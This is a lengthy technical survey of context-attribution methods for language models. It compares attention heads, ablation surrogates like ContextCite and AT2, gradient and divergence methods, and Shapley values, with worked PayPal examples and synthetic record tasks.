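Choosing the attention heads starts with 200 questions about long documents, half in English and half in Chinese. The model answers them, and a separate program compares each clause of an answer with each sentence of the evidence by representing their meanings as vectors and computing their similarity. A clause counts as supported by its best-matching sentence if their similarity is at least 0.7, and as unsupported if it is at most 0.65. The method ignores clauses in between.

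For a supported clause i, g(i) is the share of generation steps at which the head's largest weight is on the matching sentence. For an unsupported clause, c(i) is the largest share of steps at which the head's top weight falls within any single sentence. The score of the head is

r = Σ σᵢ g(i) / Σ σᵢ − Σ (1 − σᵢ) c(i) / Σ (1 − σᵢ)

with the first two sums over supported clauses and the last two over unsupported ones. A head thus scores well if it points to the matching sentence when there is one, and does not settle on any sentence when there is none. The method averages this score over the questions and keeps the best head.

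When the model answers a new question, the program averages the head's attention over the steps of each clause. It then rescales the weights so that those on the document add up to 1, and sums them within each sentence. Using the sum rather than the average matters because sentences differ in length. If two tokens in a sentence each have a weight of 0.3 and the others have none, the sum is 0.6 whether the sentence has two tokens or five, but the average is 0.3 with two tokens and 0.12 with five.

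The program must then decide whether to cite anything. For M sentences with shares A₁ to A_M, it computes

U = −(Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ) / log M

confidence = largest share − U

U is the normalised entropy, which is 0 if one sentence has all the weight and 1 if all sentences have equal weight. If the confidence is above −0.7, the program cites every sentence whose share is more than half the largest share. Otherwise it abstains.

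Suppose a document has five sentences. The first states that Enrique Lores runs PayPal, and the second is an outdated statement that Alex Chriss does. While the model generates the clause "Enrique Lores is the chief executive", the head puts attention mass of 0.24, 0.15, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03 on the five sentences, in order, and the rest outside the document. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.50, gives the first row below. The second row is for an introductory clause such as "Here is the answer".

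| Clause | Shares of the five sentences | Largest share | U | Confidence | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Enrique Lores is the chief executive" | 0.48, 0.30, 0.08, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.80 | −0.32 | Sentences 1 and 2 |
| "Here is the answer" | 0.24, 0.20, 0.20, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.00 | −0.76 | None |

The program correctly abstains on the introductory clause. For the other clause, it cites both the sentence about Lores and the outdated one, because 0.30 is more than half of 0.48. Attention weights are never negative, so the rule cannot distinguish a sentence that supports the claim from one that contradicts it.

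The threshold also makes sense only for longer documents. A perfectly even row over M sentences has a confidence of 1/M − 1, which is close to −1 for hundreds of sentences but −0.67 for three. The program can therefore never abstain on a document with three sentences or fewer.

The method did well on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries based on long documents. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences support each statement (recall) and whether each citation is relevant (precision). The table shows the average F1 scores. LongCite-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write citations.

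| Model | Citations written by the model | Sentences matched by similarity | Citations read from attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | not reported | 86.4 |

The similarity column uses the same program that helped to choose the head, so the head's attention evidently carries information that similarity alone does not. In LongCite-8B, the head's attention also gave better citations than those the model had learned to write. With Qwen2.5-7B, averaging up to ten of the best heads lowered the F1 score from 82.7 to 81.2. The decline is small, but it suggests that one well-chosen head is enough for this task. The aggregation method mattered more, since replacing sums with averages lowered the score to 77.4.

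### Where attention improves citations

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tests attention on harder cases. It defines citation failure as a valid answer with incomplete citations. In one example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document omits half the evidence.

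Buchmann and Gurevych scored citations only where the answer was correct, to separate bad citations from bad answers. Models with at least 3 billion parameters nearly always cited the right document when one was enough, but all 18 models did worse when the answer depended on several documents, mostly because they cited too few.

They then combined citations from three sources in six models: the model's own written citations, its attention during the answer, and search programs that match documents to the question and answer. The attention scores came from all heads weighted equally, from query-focused heads, or from AT2, which learns how much weight to give each head. Query-focused heads and AT2 beat equal weighting in almost every combination of model and task. This again favours selecting heads over averaging them.

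Attention helped most with longer answers. On questions about scientific articles and summaries of government reports, query-focused heads improved on the model's own citations by at least 5 percentage points on average in all six models. They also helped find the document that contains the answer, but did worse on documents needed only for an earlier step of the reasoning, such as the one about Kinshasa. They also did worse on yes-or-no questions, whose answers have hardly any words to trace. In the reasoning models, attention scores improved when Buchmann and Gurevych computed them with the written reasoning masked.

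The search programs were better at finding documents for the earlier steps, partly because they could use the question. Combining all three sources gave the best average score for every model. Attention is therefore useful alongside other ways of finding citations, but it is a poor replacement for them when an answer depends on several documents.

### Support, influence and the role of a head

The main objection to this evidence is that the citation scores measure whether the cited sentences support a statement, not whether they influenced it. GPT-4o judges support from the statement and its cited sentences alone, without testing whether the answer would change if those sentences were removed. A citation to the current article therefore gets a full score even if the model took the name Lores from parametric memory. *Reading Citations from Attention* describes its citations as traces of the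 evidence that the model used, but its F1 scores cannot confirm this. Buchmann and Gurevych make this distinction themselves, and under their benchmark a model should cite a relevant document even when it can answer from memory.

Basu and colleagues tested influence, with mixed results. For longer answers, they removed the sentences that their head ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. It changed more than when they removed the sentences chosen by competing methods, so the sentences the head ranks highest do tend to be influential.

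But Basu and colleagues also examined cases in which the model ignored the text. When they replaced the answer in the text with something that makes no sense there, such as a hyphen, the model answered from parametric memory, yet the same head still put high weight on the replacement. If the text places the Space Needle in "-" and the model answers "Seattle", an overseer who relied on this head would trace the answer to a sentence that does not contain it. When the researchers artificially increased the attention on the replacement, the model switched to it in 92% of cases. The original attention therefore showed where the replacement was but was too weak to make the model use it.

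This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that when models made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. The cases probably differ, because the model in the needle tests had failed to find the relevant text. In Basu and colleagues' tests, a head had found it, but other parts of the model outweighed the information there. If so, low attention from retrieval heads may be stronger evidence that a passage was not used than high attention is that it was used. Even low attention is not conclusive, since Lin and colleagues found that many heads outside the fixed set also copy.

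The ablations show that models need certain heads to recall information from a text, but not that a passage influences the answer whenever those heads attend to it. Masking a head also removes everything it contributes, from every token, so the result does not isolate the effect of one passage. Tran and colleagues come closer to isolating that effect, because they change the evidence when choosing their heads. But they measure the change in attention, not in the answer, and they do not regard their attributions as a complete account of how the model produces an answer. To find out whether the current article influenced the answer "Lores", someone would have to remove or alter the article and run the model again.

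## The view that only changing the evidence shows whether it was used

The claim that the current article influenced the answer "Lores" is about what the model would have answered if the article had been missing or had contained another name. Attention weights describe only the run that took place. Researchers who hold the third view therefore conclude that attention weights can at best predict, with little computation, what removing or altering the evidence would do, and that they are useful only to the extent that these predictions are accurate.

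The simplest test is leave-one-out, which Jain and Wallace applied to single words. To test a whole passage, one deletes it and computes how probable the original answer is without it. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, so each deletion takes one pass through the model. *Jevidence* (2026) notes that testing m passages takes m + 1 passes, one for the full input and one for each deletion. This takes a lot of compute for a long text, and it doesn't show what happens when two passages are missing at once.

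### Random removals and a linear model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the term context attribution for scoring each part of a supplied text by how much it influenced the answer. Their method removes many parts at once. It splits the text into sentences and keeps or drops each one at random, with equal probability. For each shortened text, it records the probability f of the original answer and converts this to log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better. After 32 or more such ablations, it fits

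log-odds of the answer ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it did not. The weight wᵢ is the score of the sentence. This linear model is called a surrogate, because it stands in for the language model when one wants to know what a removal would do.

Thirty-two ablations can be enough even for a text with more than 32 sentences, because most answers depend on only a few sentences. The fitting procedure, LASSO, takes advantage of this by setting the weights of unhelpful sentences to exactly zero. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

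To illustrate the scores, suppose that in the PayPal case the model gives "Lores" the probabilities in the table below, depending on which of the two articles it receives. A linear model then fits exactly, with a weight of 6.1 for the current article and −1.7 for the outdated one. The last column gives the total attention weight from the single head in the earlier example, which was 0.25 for the current article and 0.70 for the outdated one.

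| Articles kept | Probability of "Lores" | Log-odds | Sum of surrogate weights | Sum of attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0.98 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.90 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated only | 0.02 | −3.9 | −1.7 | 0.70 |

Unlike attention weights, the surrogate weights have a sign, so they show that the outdated article pushed the model away from its answer.

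### Two measures of a good score

Researchers commonly use two measures to judge such scores, whether they come from ablations, from attention or from anything else. The top-k drop measures how much less probable the answer becomes without the k highest-scoring parts:

top-k drop = log P(answer | full text) − log P(answer | text without its k highest-scoring parts)

A larger drop is better. In the example, the surrogate ranks the current article first. Removing that article lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.02, a top-1 drop of 3.8. The attention weights rank the outdated article first, and removing it raises the probability to 0.98, a drop of −0.09.

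The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the scores predict the effect of arbitrary removals. For m random ablations v₁ to vₘ, one adds up the scores of the parts that remain in each and compares these sums with the actual probabilities:

LDS = ρ( f(v₁), …, f(vₘ) ; s(v₁), …, s(vₘ) )

Here f(v) is the probability of the answer under ablation v, s(v) is the sum of the scores of the remaining parts, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if f and s put the ablations in the same order. In the table, the surrogate weights give the same order as the probabilities, so their LDS is 1. The order given by the attention weights has no rank correlation with the probabilities, so their LDS is 0.

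Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, similarity of meaning, and attention averaged over all heads. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so testing it only on Llama would have made it look more reliable than it is.

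Both measures use ablation as the standard, which favours methods that work by ablation. A defender of attention could object to this, but it follows from what influence means here. ContextCite also passed a test with a more independent standard. In this test, instructions planted in the text changed the model's response, so the part responsible was known. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

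### Training attention to predict removals

In their 2025 work on attention, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ablations to learn which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2 (short for Attribution with Attention), scores each part of the input as

score of part i = Σₕ θₕ aₕᵢ

where aₕᵢ is the attention mass of head h on part i, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. In Llama-3.1-8B, this makes 1,024 coefficients, which stay the same for every question and document.

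AT2's coefficients all start out equal, so before training it is the same as average attention. The researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, this time by blocking attention to the dropped tokens in every head and layer. They then adjusted the coefficients over 1,000 training steps to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining parts and the log-odds of the original answer.

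They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. They compared it with average attention, gradients, and surrogates fitted separately to each example using 32 to 256 ablations, as ContextCite does. On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and it performed about as well as the separate surrogates when those used a substantial number of ablations. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. For the question about the kicker's field goals, average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 and a surrogate with 256 ablations picked out the relevant ones. AT2's performance depended little on whether its training examples came from the task itself or from a general collection of instructions.

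Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one pass, even when the program has to recompute the attention weights because the model's software did not store them. A surrogate of similar quality needs at least 32 passes for every answer, so the savings make up for the training after about 2,000 answers.

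AT2 partly supports using attention, because it shows that attention weights can predict fairly well what removing a passage would do, provided the heads are selected or weighted, as the second view recommends. But the location of the useful heads varies by model. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly.

AT2 still needs ablations as its ground truth. Its coefficients come from them, and only further ablations can show whether its scores are still good on another model or an unusual kind of document. The same is true of *Jevidence*, which learns to score passages from attention using leave-one-out results as training targets. The published tests also average over many answers. A method that does well on them can still be wrong about the one answer an overseer is worried about, and the overseer would have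 to remove the article to find out.

### Gradients and changes in the output distribution

Two other methods avoid fitting a surrogate. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces the first, MIRAGE. It removes all the documents at once and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities shift at each token of the answer. In the answer "Enrique Lores is the chief executive", they would probably shift a lot at "Enrique" and hardly at all at "is". Wherever the shift is large enough, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have preferred without documents, perhaps "Alex". It then uses gradients to measure how sensitive the gap between the two tokens' probabilities is to tiny changes in each token of the documents. MIRAGE cites the documents containing the tokens to which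 the gap is most sensitive.

On 1,144 test examples in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time on average, or 86.7% with a threshold tuned on labelled examples. A separate model with 11 billion parameters, which judged whether each document implied the answer, reached 84.2% using machine translation. However, the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so their agreement with MIRAGE is only weak evidence about whether the document influenced the answer. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change, which may poorly predict the effect of removing the whole document.

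The second method, ARC-JSD, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, is a form of leave-one-out that compares whole probability distributions. It removes sentence cᵢ and adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergence at every token j of the answer:

score of cᵢ = Σⱼ JSD( Pⱼ with the full text, Pⱼ without cᵢ )

Across three question-answering datasets and four models, ARC-JSD was on average about 11 percentage points more accurate than ContextCite with 256 ablations at finding the relevant sentence. For Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA, ARC-JSD's accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 68.4% for ContextCite. ARC-JSD was also up to three times faster, because it needs only one pass per sentence plus one for the full text, and a HotpotQA text has 51 sentences on average.

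The divergence measures only the size of a shift. In the PayPal example, removing the outdated article raises the probability of "Lores" from 0.90 to 0.98, and ARC-JSD would give the article a positive score for that change. An overseer would have to look at the probabilities to see that the article supported the other name.

### Relevance is a poor substitute

Assuming that the model used the documents most relevant to the question would take even less computation. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on sets of documents in which exactly two each contained a different correct answer and the rest were filler. It measured how well various scores separated the two from the filler, using the AUC, which is the chance that a document with an answer scores higher than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

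With 24 documents and filler from unrelated questions, two measures of relevance had AUCs close to 1, while leave-one-out had 0.829. The relevance measures were BM25, a standard measure of shared words, and a measure of similarity in meaning. The researchers then replaced the filler with hard negatives, documents about the same question that contain no correct answer. In sets of three documents, BM25 had an AUC of 0.444 and similarity had 0.484, no better than guessing. Leave-one-out had 0.876 with three documents and 0.824 with 24.

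Real search results resemble the second kind of filler. The outdated article about Alex Chriss is highly relevant to the question of who runs PayPal, so a relevance score could easily credit it with the answer "Lores". The comparison is a reason for caution about scores computed from the question's attention alone, but it doesn't show that attention weights fail in the same way. The AUC for leave-one-out could also understate its accuracy, because the experiment counts both documents with an answer as necessary. If the model ignored one of them, a correct low score would count as an error.

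### Comparing no evidence, isolated evidence and the full text

An overseer may also want to know how well a model uses evidence in general, before looking at any single answer. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposed a protocol for this. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with only the passages that contain the evidence, with the full text, and with passages that a search component retrieved. If S is the average quality of the answers, the share of the possible benefit that the model gets under condition c is

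ratio(c) = (S_c − S_none) / (S_isolated − S_none)

Suppose that two models both score 0.60 with the full text and 0.90 with isolated evidence, but the first scores 0.10 with no evidence and the second 0.50. The first model gains 0.50 from the full text out of a possible 0.80, a ratio of 0.63. The second gains 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, a ratio of 0.25. The second model owes most of its full-text accuracy to parametric memory.

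The ratio makes sense only if isolated evidence improves the answers, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. It can exceed 1 if the full text contains helpful details that the isolated passages lack, or fall below 0 if the extra text makes the answers worse. Xia therefore reports the ordinary scores alongside it. In 18,000 answers from five open models, the models benefited less on artificial tasks from evidence inside a long text than from the same evidence alone. On two sets of questions that combine several documents, they did better with the full text than with the retrieved passages.

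Xia presents the ratio as a description of behaviour and makes no claim about the computation inside the model. The ratio applies to groups of questions, so a model with a ratio of 0.9 may still have taken the name Lores from memory. Testing whether a single answer used the evidence still requires removing or altering particular documents.

### When two documents state the same fact

The main difficulty with removing documents is that those found for the same question tend to overlap. For this reason, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat retrieved documents as independent.

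Suppose the model receives two current articles, both of which name Lores as PayPal's chief executive. The answer "Lores" has a probability of 0.95 with both articles, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither. Removing both articles therefore lowers the probability by 0.75. Leave-one-out compares only the first two figures and gives each article a score of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. From these scores, an overseer might mistakenly conclude that the model had answered from memory.

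The two small leave-one-out scores are correct, because, as influence is defined, each article had little influence on its own, though the pair had a great deal. It would be a mistake to infer from these scores that the articles did not matter.

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit differently. One adds the documents to the input in every possible order and averages how much each document changes the outcome when it arrives. With two articles, there are two orders. When the first article comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.94, a gain of 0.74. When it comes second, it adds only 0.01. Its Shapley value is therefore

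½ (0.94 − 0.20) + ½ (0.95 − 0.94) = 0.375

The second article gets the same, and the two values add up to the full 0.75. In general, for a set D of n documents, the value of document j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of documents without j, |S| is the number of documents in S, and v(S) is the probability of the answer, or its logarithm, when the model receives only S.

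A Shapley value divides credit among the articles, and it need not equal the effect of any removal. In the example, the Shapley value is 0.375, but no removal changes the probability by that amount. An overseer should use the 0.01 change from removing one article to judge whether the answer would survive that article's retraction, and the 0.75 change from removing both to judge whether the answer came from the articles at all.

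ContextCite gives each article partial credit in such cases. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each article a weight of about 2.2, but it predicts a probability of 0.40 with neither article, when the actual probability is 0.20. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear model would fail when many sources contain the same information, and arithmetic supports them. If ten sentences state the fact, a random ablation removes all ten only once in 1,024 times. A set of 32 ablations has only about a 3% chance of including such a case, so the linear model would almost never show that the answer depends on those sentences.

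Rescaling the scores does not help. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) converts positive leave-one-out effects into shares of their total, and treats a passage as a source of the answer if its share is at least as large as an even split would give it. The two articles would each get a share of one half and pass, even if the model knew the answer from training and gave it a probability of 0.94 with no articles.

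*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in practice. It took 100 questions with ten documents each, five of them relevant, and searched exhaustively for the group of documents whose joint removal hurt the answer most. In Mistral-7B, between 57% and 61% of the documents that leave-one-out ranked highest belonged to that group, depending on its size. For exact Shapley values, the figure was 77% to 80%, and ContextCite with 100 ablations did almost as well. ARC-JSD also removes one sentence at a time, but Li and colleagues used it successfully to find the single most relevant sentence, and removing parts one by one is much better suited to that than to finding a group.

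Shapley values can depend on the order of the evidence. When Nematov and colleagues gave Mistral-7B two near-duplicate texts, whichever came first got the higher score. In the example they print, the answer also used the first copy's wording. Since these methods measure the probability of the exact words of the original answer, the score may reflect the shared wording as well as the fact.

The methods also scored documents too low when they were needed only for an earlier step. One question asked for the salary of the most popular actor on a fictional planet. The document that stated the salary scored much higher than the one that identified the actor, whichever came first. Buchmann and Gurevych found the same weakness in attention scores, so switching from attention to ablation does not fix it.

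### Altering a fact instead of deleting it

Parametric memory can act like a second copy of a document. If the model learned about Lores in training, deleting the only current article may lower the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.94, even if the model was reading the name from the article. Altering the article can show whether the model used the article or its memory, as when Basu and colleagues changed the Space Needle's location to New York. If the model still answers "Lores" after the name in the article is replaced with an invented one, it was relying on memory.

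Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six models by replacing a value, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages. The models repeated the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear outcome, and within one model family the rate mostly rose with model size. Leave-one-out deletion predicted these cases poorly, with AUCs from 0.541 to 0.667. Removing evidence and changing it are therefore separate tests that can give different results for the same answer, so an evaluator has to choose between them.

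Changing the evidence also partly tests how believable the change is, because a model that would accept a plausible date may reject an absurd one. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the new date was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the new value and the original, with a note that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues had at first left the passage titles unchanged, and correcting this mistake roughly halved the measured rates.

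### Unusual inputs and growing cost

Every ablation tests the model on a different input from the one it had when it gave the answer. Random ablations remove about half of the sentences, leaving disjointed text unlike most of the model's training data. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the rest. In an example from the *ContextCite* paper, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The answer's probability may therefore drop because the remaining text confuses the model, rather than because evidence is missing. The same doubt arises when researchers mask the filler in a long input.

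Liu and colleagues checked whether deleting documents affected the results by shifting the positions of the others. They replaced documents with neutral text of the same length instead, and the results hardly changed. This suggests that the shift in position matters little, although it does not rule out the other side effects. Researchers can check ablation more strictly on tasks where they know which passage contains the answer.

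Keeping the original answer fixed causes a different problem. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and is 34 years old, an ablation may trace the birth year to a document but find no source for the age, because the model can calculate the age from the birth year it has already written. The document still influenced the age indirectly, through the birth year.

The cost depends on how many parts the text has:

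| Method | Passes for 10 parts | Passes for 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 101 |
| ContextCite with 32 ablations | 32 | 32 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| AT2, after 64,000 passes of training | less than half of one | less than half of one |

Passes through a longer text also take longer. The passes for different ablations can run in parallel, which saves time but not computing power. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the computing power leave-one-out needs, such as reusing stored computations, starting with large blocks of text, and running the ablations on a smaller model. Using a smaller model is risky for an overseer, because it may have learned different facts in training and so depend on different documents.

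More documents also make each one's influence harder to detect. Liu and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the number of documents reduces the share that counts as used by about 38%. Repetition among the documents explained only part of this decline. The result also depends on the threshold for "used". When the researchers let the model write a new answer for each set of documents, longer and more hedged answers distorted the scores, and up to 37% of the documents that didn't contain an answer appeared to have had an influence.

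## Do attention and dependence agree when the needed evidence is known?

Attention and ablation are easiest to compare on texts made of invented facts, because researchers then know which records the model needs. Attention should often point away from those records if the first view is right, and toward them, in the right heads, if the second is. Allchin tested both predictions by masking records and checking whether the answer changed, first in small models trained for the purpose and then in open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

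### Records, rivals and chains

For the small models, every text has 32 blocks of eight tokens. Each block holds one record, consisting of a key and its value, padded with filler. A query at the end gives a key, and the model has to produce the matching value.

In the simplest task, only one record has the queried key. In the overwriting task, the text sets the same key three times with different values, and only the last is correct. In the chained task, the record for the queried key contains a second key, the record for the second key contains a third, and only the third record contains the value. Of the other two tasks, one repeats the same record and the other requires the model to count records of one kind.

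Allchin trained five transformers on these tasks from different random seeds, each with 10.7 million parameters and six layers of eight heads. Four of them answered at least 95% of the chained questions correctly. The fifth answered only 7% correctly, so Allchin left it out of the chained experiments.

Allchin masks a record by subtracting 10,000, in every head and layer, from the attention scores that positions outside the record assign to its tokens. Softmax then gives those tokens practically no weight. The other tokens keep their positions, whereas deleting the record would shift the rest of the text.

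Masking a single record shows whether the answer changes without it, and masking all but a few records shows whether the model still answers correctly with only those few. In the simplest task, masking the needed record changed the answer in 98% of examples, while masking another record at random never did. Overwriting records with filler gave the same result as masking in all 200 examples that Allchin checked.

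### Attention to records that the answer does not need

Allchin compared these results with the attention mass that the answer position puts on each block, pooled over layers and heads. Even without any selection of heads, the most attended block in the simplest task was the right one in 99% of the examples that the models solved. This counts against any version of the first view in which attention weights have little to do with what a model relies on.

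In the overwriting task, by contrast, the models often attended strongly to obsolete records. Allchin took the smallest set of blocks that held 90% of the answer position's attention to the records. In all five models, this set included at least one obsolete record in every example. Much of this overlap could occur by chance, because the set had 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks on average, and 14 random blocks would include at least one of the two obsolete records about 70% of the time. The three most attended blocks provide stronger evidence. They included an obsolete record in 70% to 99% of examples, depending on the model, compared with about 18% for three random blocks.

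The models did not need the obsolete records, since they usually answered correctly with only the current record visible. Allchin's explanation is that attention retrieves everything that matches the queried key, and later layers select the current value. The obsolete record may still shift the answer's probability a little, which would count as influence in the sense used here, but it doesn't determine the answer.

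Training the same design again also changed which blocks received most of the attention more than it changed which blocks masking identified as evidence. Allchin measured the overlap between two models' sets of blocks as the number of blocks in both sets divided by the number in either. In the overwriting task, the 90% attention sets overlapped by 0.43 on average, and the sets that masking identified overlapped by 0.81. So two models can rely on the same record while spreading their attention quite differently.

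### Records that the answer needs but attention misses

For the chained task, Allchin trained a selector, a small separate network that reads the text and the query and predicts which blocks the model will attend to when it answers. The selector kept 3 of the 32 blocks, and the model answered with the rest masked. If the model attends to the records it needs, accuracy should hardly fall.

With selectors trained on attention, accuracy averaged 37%, 98%, 48% and 93% for the four models, with individual runs from 36% to 98%. Selectors of the same design trained on the records known to matter reached at least 99% for every model. In the worst case, the attention-trained selector always kept the first and last records of the chain but never the middle one. Keeping the model's three most attended blocks directly gave 41% to 98%, so the selector didn't cause the low accuracy. Keeping more blocks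 didn't reliably help. In the weakest model, accuracy fell from 41% with three blocks to 26% with eight because the added blocks were distractors.

With the full text, all four models answered these questions almost perfectly, so their accuracy gave no hint of whose attention could be trusted.

In another experiment, Allchin limited only the answer position to its three most attended blocks and let all earlier positions attend to any block. Accuracy was 96% to 100%, which shows that the answer position did not need to attend to the middle record directly. The model still needed that record, but an earlier position had already attended to it and passed the result forward.

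If the record's content travelled through other positions, following the attention weights backwards ought to find it. Attention rollout does this by adding up all paths, and it gave 24% to 99%. Allchin got better results by keeping only the strongest path to each position. The trace starts with a strength r of 1 at the answer position and 0 elsewhere, then moves down through the layers and updates every position j:

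rⱼ ← max( rⱼ, maxᵢ rᵢ αᵢⱼ )

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight from position i to position j, averaged over the layer's heads. In the earlier example, the answer position put 0.9 on a full stop that had put 0.8 on "Lores". The name therefore gets a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.18 under rollout. On the chained task, the three blocks with the highest scores gave 90% to 99%, so the chain was present in the attention weights, but not at the answer position.

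In the overwriting task, the trace's top three blocks included an obsolete record in 91% to 100% of examples, which is worse than plain attention. Following paths can recover evidence that the answer position no longer attends to, but it can't show which of the retrieved evidence the model then discounted.

Training also affects how much of a chain shows up in the model's attention at the answer. Allchin made a harder version of the task by shuffling the positions of the chain's records and adding two decoy chains to every text. After a model had learned this version, a selector trained on its attention reached 97%.

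### The same tests on pretrained models

Small models trained on artificial records could be a special case, so Allchin repeated the overwriting task in English with models from Alibaba (Qwen), 01.AI (Yi) and Google (Gemma). Each text had 16 sentences assigning codes to names, two of them obsolete, and the model chose its answer from written candidates. In every example that a model solved, masking the current sentence changed the answer, and that sentence alone was enough to preserve it.

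The table shows how often at least one obsolete sentence got more attention than the current one. The first sentence of a text is an attention sink, so the last column leaves out texts that begin with an obsolete sentence.

| Model | Accuracy | Obsolete sentence ahead, all texts | Obsolete sentence ahead, sink cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23% | 83% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 72% | not reported |
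| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% | 29% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 45% | not reported |

If attention were unrelated to which sentence was current, one of the two obsolete sentences would receive the most attention two-thirds of the time. Yi's rate was close to that, at 65%, so its pooled attention contained almost no information about which code was current, even though the model always chose the current code. Qwen2.5-7B's attention was more informative, but an obsolete sentence still received more attention than the current one in more than a quarter of its correct answers.

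Picking the two most attended sentences works better than picking only one. With the first sentence excluded, keeping only the two most attended of the remaining sentences preserved 92% to 95% of the correct answers in the three models that solved the task. So pooled attention is fairly good for finding the group of sentences about the right name, but much worse for ranking the sentences within that group.

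The obsolete sentences did influence Gemma's answers. Gemma often chose an obsolete code, but its accuracy rose to 100% when everything except the current sentence was masked. Its attention favoured an obsolete sentence about as often as Qwen2.5-7B's did, even though Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of the questions correctly. The attention figures alone would therefore not have shown which model the obsolete sentences misled.

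Allchin also wrote a chained task in English. One sentence connects the name in the question to another sentence, which contains the answer but not the name. The Qwen models tested with the connecting sentence masked did no better than guessing, so they needed both sentences. Yi could sometimes answer without the connecting sentence. The next table shows how often the two most attended sentences were the right pair, among the questions each model solved. Two random sentences would be the right pair about 1% of the time.

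| Model | Solved, out of 200 | All heads pooled | Best 16 heads pooled | One selected head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 159 | 1% | 18% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 190 | 6% | 41% | 65% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 179 | 6% | 63% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 7% | 35% | 47% |

To select heads, Allchin used 200 other questions, showed each with its sentences in four different orders, and preferred heads whose most attended sentence belonged to the chain in every order. The second view is correct that pooling loses information that a single head can provide. But the selected head still picked out all the needed sentences in only 39% to 71% of the solved questions, and choosing the best head on the test questions themselves did not raise the highest figure above 71%.

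In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the choice of head also depended on the selection method. When Allchin chose heads using the sentences that changed the answer when masked, instead of the known chain, the top two heads swapped places and the share of complete pairs fell from 47% to 13%. In the other three models, both methods chose the same head.

The backward trace worked well on the small models, but it found both sentences in at most 10% of cases in the three pretrained models where Allchin tried it. Averaged attention weights do not show how the connecting sentence affects the answer in these models.

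### How evidence reaches the answer through other tokens

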